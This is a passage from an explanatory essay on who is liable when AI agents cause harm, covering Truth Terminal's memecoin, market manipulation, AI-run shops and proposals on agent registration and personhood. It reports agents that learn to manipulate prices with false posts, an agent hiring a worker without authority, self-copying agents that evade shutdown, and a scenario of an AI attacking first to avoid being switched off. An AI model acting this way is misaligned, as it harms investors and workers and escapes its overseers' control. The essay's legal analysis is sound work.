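The second row is the least certain. In October 2024 Ayrey said that he didn't post to the account and had deleted only two posts, according to Daily Dot, and told his followers that the bot "writes all of its own tweets", as quoted by The Defiant. But in an interview for CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described selecting among the model's possible continuations. A year later he told Walker that it couldn't post without him, because full autonomy would be "irresponsible". The statements are consistent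 if the model wrote every word and Ayrey decided which words to post. With that much human approval, Truth Terminal was closer to a tool than to a digital agent. It couldn't trade by itself either. Lazar notes that people tried to trick the bot into sending them money, which was pointless because it could act only through Ayrey.

Outsiders had no way to check any of this. Nous Research, an AI developer, points out that agents on social platforms can't prove their autonomy. This mattered to GOAT holders, because the price plunged when somebody took a spelling mistake as evidence that a human was writing the posts. Ayrey therefore knew something that could move the price and that nobody else could verify. He held 1.25 million GOAT and said he hadn't traded any of it. His reason, quoted by BeInCrypto, was that he knew too much about how the bot worked and "it wouldn't be fair".

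On 29 October, hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to advertise their own memecoin. The wallets and the bot's account were safe, but the attack shows that an account whose posts move prices is worth stealing.

According to CryptoRank, Ayrey was legally responsible for the wallet and set up a foundation to take it over. Walker gives the wallet's peak value in 2025 as $50 million in one place and $66 million in another. By October 2025 the account had nearly 250,000 followers, and Ayrey was still building the non-profit body that is meant to hold its assets until the law lets an AI own property. The GOAT coin was worth about $80 million in total by that month, and $13.5 million on 5 June 2026, according to Sanders (2026), in *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Hits 24 Hour Trading Volume of $6.26 Million*. An investment of $1,000 made when the coin's total value was $1 billion would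 have fallen to about $14 by that date.

### Proving manipulation when nobody planned it

Laws against market manipulation mostly rest on the assumption that a person planned it. In a "pump and dump", as Byrd defines it, someone makes false or exaggerated claims about a security they own, intending to raise its price before selling. Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them, which gives a false impression of supply or demand. In 2022 Byrd showed that a learning program could also discover spoofing by accident.

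Intent is hard to find in the posting simulation. The deployer wants a profit, which is legal. The language model writes in the tone it is given. The trading program picks numbers that have made money before, and it can't be prosecuted because it isn't a legal person. A regulator would have to look instead at what the deployer knew.

The main American anti-fraud rule for securities requires a guilty state of mind, although most courts accept recklessness, which roughly means ignoring an obvious danger. For some kinds of fraud in the sale of securities, the SEC has to prove only negligence. Under these standards, a deployer's position might look like this:

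| What the deployer did | What a regulator could probably prove |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to talk up its own holdings | Intent |
| Saw in the records that it was doing so and left it running | Intent, or at least recklessness |
| Let it trade and post without any testing | Negligence, perhaps recklessness |
| Tested it carefully and found nothing wrong | Neither |

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on motive. A trade that is likely to give a misleading signal can breach the regulation whatever the trader intended, and a person who spreads false information is liable if they ought to have known it was false. The second rule would matter for an agent that posts, because language models produce false statements. One post in Byrd's simulation described a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened, and also accused unnamed traders of a pump and dump.

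Regulators could run a copy of the agent with its posts switched off, as Byrd did, and measure the difference in profit, which they can't do with a person. But this wouldn't establish what the deployer knew. A law based on knowledge also gives deployers a reason not to study their agents' posts, since doing so may create evidence against them. Published experiments like Byrd's at least make it harder for a professional firm to claim it didn't foresee the effect.

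Truth Terminal falls outside much of this law. SEC staff said in February 2025 that typical memecoins aren't securities, so federal securities law doesn't protect their buyers, although other fraud laws may apply. It is also hard to call "I endorse this" a false statement when the coin is widely known to be a joke.

### Three ways to close the gap

Lawmakers could make deployers strictly liable, whatever they knew or intended. This would raise *k*, the deployer's share of the loss, and remove the reward for staying ignorant of what their agents do. But intent is often all that separates manipulation from ordinary business. A market maker that cancels a quote because futures prices have moved looks the same to an outside observer as a spoofer. An honest post about a good product can also raise the price of shares the deployer owns. If every such rise could lead to a claim, careful firms would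 stop posting, while anonymous memecoin promoters would carry on.

A duty to supervise is more moderate. European trading firms already have to test their algorithms, and regulators could extend this requirement to anything the algorithms publish. A firm could check whether its agent's tone follows its holdings and whether switching off the posts reduces its profit. This would work better than reading every post. At one post every 30 seconds, a reader who spent a minute on each would need two hours for every hour of trading in a single share, and might find nothing wrong with any of them.

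That is reasonable to ask of a bank with a compliance department. A retail investor who connects one chatbot to a brokerage and a social media account couldn't do it. Even a bank could miss the problem if the simulated readers in its tests behaved differently from real ones.

The simplest rule to state is that no agent may have permission both to trade and to publish. A regulator would then have to prove only that an agent had both permissions, without investigating anyone's state of mind. American rules offer a partial precedent by making brokers restrict how their analysts trade the shares they write about.

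But a deployer could run two agents, one to post and one to trade. If both learn from their shared profits, they could find the same scheme together. The rule would have to cover the deployer as a whole, but a broker usually can't see what else its customers' agents do. Truth Terminal illustrates another gap. It had a stake in the price of GOAT without having to buy any, because strangers sent it the coins.

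A complete ban would also stop some useful work. Activist short sellers investigate a company, bet that its shares will fall and then publish what they found. Few people would pay for the investigation without the bet. In 2020 Hindenburg Research bet against the truck maker Nikola and published its findings, and a jury later convicted Nikola's founder of fraud (President Trump pardoned him in 2025).

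EU law already takes a milder approach. Under it, someone manipulates the market if they take a position, voice an opinion in the media and profit from the effect on the price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. An agent could easily disclose its holdings in every post. The follower in Byrd's simulation would have ignored the disclosure because it reacted only to tone, and human readers may take a large holding as a sign of confidence. The price of GOAT rose even though Truth Terminal had posted its wallet address publicly and anyone could look up how much it held.

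## Proposals to register agents or give them legal status

Andy Ayrey set up a foundation to take over Truth Terminal's coins because software can't own anything. A digital agent can accept a contract, make a payment or publish an accusation, but it can't be sued in its own name or hold legal title to assets, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* points out. A court can't imprison it either. When it does harm, somebody else has to pay, or the victim bears the loss.

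### How the law finds somebody to pay

Agency law makes a principal honour deals that an agent had authority to make, or seemed to have authority to make because of something the principal did. Suppose a shop tells its purchasing manager never to spend more than $500, and the manager orders $3,000 worth of rubber gloves. The supplier had no way to know about the limit, so it can probably make the shop pay.

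Software isn't an agent in this legal sense, but courts can reach a similar result by treating it as the deployer's tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in almost every American state, lets software form a binding contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had given a wrong answer about a refund. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own answer, but the tribunal disagreed.

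A company is a legal person, so it can hold an agent's bank account, sign its contracts and be sued. It also limits what its owners can lose. Meow, which sells banking services for AI agents, recommends in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* that each agent get a separate limited liability company (LLC) to limit the owner's worst-case loss. If a firm with $5 million puts an agent in a company that holds $10,000, and the agent does $200,000 of damage, the firm normally loses no more than $10,000 and the rest of the loss falls on others. A court may ignore the separation if the owner mixes the companies' money, but the owner can avoid this by keeping the money separate.

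Victims may therefore go unpaid for three reasons. They may be unable to find the deployer. They may find it but fail to show that it is liable, especially if the model's developer, the maker of the agent software and the user each controlled part of what happened. Or the deployer may be liable but have no money. The deployer's share of the loss, *k* in the formula, is roughly the product of three numbers:

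k = t × f × a

Here t is the chance that victims trace the deployer, f is the chance that a court then holds it liable, and a is the share of the damage that the deployer's assets or insurance cover. For a bank, t and a are close to 1. For the developer of an anonymous swarm of agents, t is close to 0, so f and a hardly matter.

### Project Vend and its successors

In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let an AI agent, Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared after the companies gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a checklist to follow before quoting a price.

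They also gave it an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Catalini and colleagues predict this weakness in AI checkers.

Some of the errors could have led to legal claims:

- The two agents were ready to agree a fixed price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January. An employee pointed out that a 1958 federal law bans such contracts.
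- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a security officer. This was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.
- An employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a certain name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that a man called Mihir had won the job itself.

Anthropic doesn't discuss who would have been liable, but it would have had to be a company or a person. Because two companies were involved, a claimant might have had to sue both. The agent couldn't make payments itself, so a person had to check each purchase.

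Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of whole businesses. Its San Francisco store, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 under an agent called Luna, which had a $100,000 budget and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In August, Luna fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after losing track of a policy it had written, as Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. By September the store was losing money fast, according to an SFGate report reposted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

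A Stockholm café run by another agent, Mona, took in $5,700 in its first few weeks and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, lists 3,000 rubber gloves among the purchases, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee said Mona lost track of old orders once they no longer fit in the model's working memory. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that in November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days.

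Stronger models haven't solved the problem of finding customers. In a test that began on 30 November, three frontier models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help, and ran them for 77 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules. The results listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* give these totals:

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
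|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and the model that sold nothing lost the least. But few human founders make a profit in their first three days, and the rules banned unsolicited messages, which agents can send more cheaply than people.

The Andon Market experiment worked legally because Andon Labs took on the store's legal obligations. The company signed the three-year lease, as blooloop's *Andon Market* notes, and it formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026), so the dismissed worker has an ordinary employer to complain about. If the agent, Luna, had operated through its own company with no money, the worker and the landlord might have had nobody worth suing.

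### An agent that pays its own bills

A more extreme possibility is an agent that no longer has anybody behind it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define such a system as one that can work without human oversight, earn and spend enough to keep itself running, move or copy itself between computers, and adapt when conditions change. They describe four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
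|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools on a sponsor's accounts, with the sponsor's money | The sponsor switches it off |
| 2 | Earn at least what it spends | Its hosting company shuts down the machine or account |
| 3 | Also copy itself to new machines | Companies remove copies faster than it makes them |
| 4 | Also test and install changes to its own code and strategy | No single company or authority can |

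An agent reaches level 2 when

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

On many days, the Stockholm café failed this test on the first cost alone, before counting rent, wages and pastries. A purely online agent has a better chance of passing. Qu and colleagues cite a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week, according to its developer, and an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Those earnings would slightly exceed the model's running cost, but the two figures come from different systems, and one good week doesn't show that the income would last.

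At Level 3, the number of copies grows as long as an agent starts new ones faster than hosting companies remove them, for example if it starts three a day and they remove two. But every copy has to cover its own costs, so an unprofitable agent that copies itself only runs out of money sooner.

Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists, but the components do, including cryptocurrency wallets that software can control and cloud services that accept payment from those wallets. Their partial examples include Truth Terminal and Spore.fun, a project in which agents compete and reproduce. Most such systems depend on a single source of income, usually memecoins. Claw Times reports that an agent called Manfred has its own company, tax number and US bank account, but according to Rentier Digital its developer signed as guarantor, so a human is still liable for the company's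 debts.

Qu and colleagues suggest that someone might build an agent they can't control in order to receive a share of any surplus, or simply as an experiment. Payments would make the creator easier to find because investigators could trace them, but an experimenter who takes nothing leaves no such trail. The agent's behaviour then can't be predicted from a deployer's incentives, because no deployer gains or loses from what it does. The agent might still drift into fraud if that covered its expenses more reliably than blog posts did.

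### One agent under different rules

For now, most agents will have a deployer behind them, so it helps to consider how each proposal would change the deployer's incentives. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has a 1% chance each month of doing $200,000 of damage, which makes the expected damage $2,000 a month. Victims trace the deployer in 40% of cases, courts hold the deployer liable in half of those, and the deployer has $50,000 in assets.

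| Rule | t | f | a | k | Deployer's expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Ban on AI personhood | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Strict liability alone | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | $200 |
| Registration alone | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | $250 |
| Registered AI-run company with $100,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $500 |
| Strict liability with full insurance | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | $800 |
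| Registration, strict liability and full insurance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $2,000 |

The three numbers are multiplied together, so raising one achieves little while the others stay low. The table also assumes that everyone obeys the rule, but the deployers who do the most harm are the least likely to obey it.

### Registration

Hadfield and Koh compare agents to people in growing cities, where traders could no longer rely on knowing everyone they dealt with. States responded by registering people and, later, companies. One option Hadfield and Koh discuss is to require that any agent entering into a contract or transaction be registered to an identified person or company, who would be legally accountable for everything the agent does.

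Alan Chan and colleagues describe the technical side of registering agents in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). An identifier would distinguish one running agent from another and could include information such as which safety tests the agent has passed. A separate link would tie the agent to a legal person. A shop could then check that an agent has such a link without learning the customer's name. If something went wrong, a court could order the registry to reveal the name.

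Registration does not change *k* for a firm that victims can already find, and it adds a little to the firm's running costs. Private users would lose more. A resident whose agent writes to a regulator about an employer may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a leaked registry would show who uses agents and for what. Identified agents are also easier to exclude, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows, so shops could use the registry to block agents that find customers lower prices.

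An obvious problem with registration is that fraudsters won't register, or will pay somebody with no money to do it for them. Supporters can answer that number plates don't stop car thieves either, but they make a car without plates conspicuous. This answer is a good one where a gatekeeper can check registration, such as when an agent opens a bank account or sends orders to a stock exchange. It is much weaker for letters, phone calls and online posts, where an unregistered agent can pass as a person.

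### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Registration identifies the deployer but doesn't make it liable. Liability without fault is rare, and Hadfield and Koh note that even strict liability for products now has exceptions for harm that nobody could foresee or prevent. This matters more as instructions get vaguer, because someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" has authorised almost any action but has foreseen few of the actions the agent might take.

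Under strict liability, victims would only have to show that the agent caused the harm. This would also help when several companies each control part of an agent, because victims could claim from the deployer, which could then seek to recover the money from the model's developer. Deployers would pay a regular premium for compulsory insurance, which would cover losses larger than their assets.

Careful deployers could subsidise careless ones. Suppose half of all agents have a 0.2% monthly chance of the $200,000 loss and half have a 1.8% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone at least $2,000 a month. At that price, a careful deployer pays $1,600 more than its expected loss and may give up its agent, while a careless one pays $1,600 less than its expected loss. An insurer that tests agents and reads their logs can instead charge the careful deployer $400 and the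 careless one $3,600. It would need a record of past claims to do this well, and new models can make that record out of date within months.

Some deployers would insure too little or operate from abroad. Others would pay somebody to click "approve" 5,000 times a day so that their agent formally counted as a tool. The legal test would need to depend on whether that person had enough time to judge each action.

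Critics can fairly object that strict liability punishes people who did nothing wrong. If an unpredictable software fault caused a café owner's agent to libel a supplier, the owner would have to pay even after following every instruction in the manual. But employers are already liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully they hired. The café owner also chose to use the agent and keeps the savings, whereas the supplier had no say. This seems a good reason to make commercial deployers pay. For a private user whose agent books holidays, it would probably be fairer to require the company that sells the agent to buy the insurance.

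Strict liability does little about harm spread thinly over many people. If fake letters make every genuine letter to a council slightly less persuasive, no single resident loses enough to make suing worthwhile, so insurers have no claims to pay.

### Legal status for agents

Lawmakers could instead make the agent itself legally responsible. Hadfield and Koh's second option is to let people sue it in its own name, as they can sue a company, provided it has assets that a court can seize. Qu and colleagues suggest a limited form of this, in which courts could fine the agent or order it to stop, and it would have to carry insurance or post a bond. The insurance or bond would at least give victims some money to claim if the agent kept running after its deployer was gone.

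A fine can be effective without deterring the agent, because an agent that pays for its own servers stops running when its money runs out. But Qu and colleagues also point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level. Courts could seize a bank account, but to block the use of a wallet they might have to forbid hosting companies and exchanges from accepting its payments, and some of these businesses will be abroad.

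In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give a different reason for legal status. They consider future AIs that are very capable and have goals of their own. People can switch such an AI off or change its goals at any time, so its best option may be to attack first, and people who know this have reason to attack first too. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for certain wrongs. Each side would then gain from continued trade and lose that gain by attacking. The argument depends on the AI valuing what it can get through trade and expecting people to keep their promises. These rights would also let an AI grow rich, which could make a later attack more dangerous. Today's agents mostly act for a principal, so the proposal has little bearing on them yet.

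Software may be able to get much of this status without any new law. In the mid-2010s, the law professor Shawn Bayern described how a founder could set up an LLC, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then leave. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for about 90 days, but two such companies might own each other so that each always has a member. It is doubtful that a court would accept this arrangement, which would also help deployers who want to give up responsibility for their software.

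Delaware is considering an official version with an owner who has to stay. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage from day to day. The company, not the AI, would be the legal person. Its rules would include the following:

- A single member, either a person or an organisation, must keep the company adequately funded.
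- The company must log its activities and tell the people it deals with that it is a test entity and how to complain.
- The member doesn't owe the company's debts, except after underfunding it or using it for fraud or a wilful breach of law.
- A committee decides which companies may take part, and officials can suspend them.
- Banking is excluded, and the programme ends after 30 months.

The main cost to honest users would be tied-up capital. If $100,000 could earn 5% elsewhere, keeping it in the company costs $5,000 a year. A deployer who finds this too expensive can use an ordinary LLC, which needs no minimum capital, and name a human manager who does whatever the software recommends.

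The main problem is the liability shield. A member can take the profits each year and, if the agent does $2 million of damage, lose only what is in the company. Qu and colleagues warn that full personhood could be used in the same way, and would keep some liability for whoever enables or benefits from the agent. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez reply that a ban would push the activity offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach, and that consumer and criminal law would still apply in full. Limited liability also protects the owners of companies that people run. How well the plan protects victims therefore depends on what counts as adequate funding. A sum that covers an unpaid supplier may be far too small for an agent that can repeat a mistake 10,000 times.

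Both writers have an interest in the plan. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership that is developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would sit on the committee. They promise a trial "in daylight", but the bill would exempt many of the records from the state's freedom of information law, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). On 26 October, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). By 19 November nobody had introduced the bill. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, according to its draft text (Delaware House of Representatives, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, 2026).

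### Laws against AI personhood

Other states are moving in the opposite direction:

| State | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law enacted in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Law enacted in 2024 |
| Tennessee | Law signed in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio, South Carolina, Washington, Missouri | Bills pending in June 2026 |
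| Kentucky | Proposal announced in September 2026 |

Most of these dates come from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) covers Tennessee, and James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) covers Kentucky. The wording differs between states. Idaho and Utah stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Kentucky's proposal would also stop anyone from using AI as a shield against criminal liability.

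Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, wants to prevent a company from blaming a car crash on its software, according to Kiowa County Press's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. Courts already tend to reject that defence, as Air Canada found. A ban on AI personhood therefore leaves *k* unchanged and stops a later law or judgment from lowering it. The ban takes almost nothing away from honest users today, though it could deny them a useful legal form in future.

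A ban on legal personhood for software is also easy to get around, because a deployer can put an agent in charge of an LLC, which is already a legal person, and keep almost no money in it. The ban doesn't help anyone find an anonymous deployer either. A legislature that wanted to stop companies from shifting blame would achieve more by requiring companies run by agents to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance.

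The Regulatory Review objects that these laws are premature and permanently close a question that researchers are still studying. It notes that Anthropic calls its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain". A supporter can reply that a legislature can repeal a statute if the evidence changes, while taking property and contracts away from millions of AIs would be much harder. That is a reasonable argument for waiting to grant rights, but it doesn't justify a law declaring that AI can't be conscious. A vote can't settle a scientific question, and the law can determine who pays for a car crash without answering it.

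Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, also oppose personhood, partly because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms, so it is hard to say which entity would hold the rights. This also complicates punishment, since a court that fines one copy of an agent may leave a thousand others untouched. They also recommend registration and control by natural persons. Unlike the state bans, this would give victims somebody to look for, but it would leave little room for a company like Delaware's.
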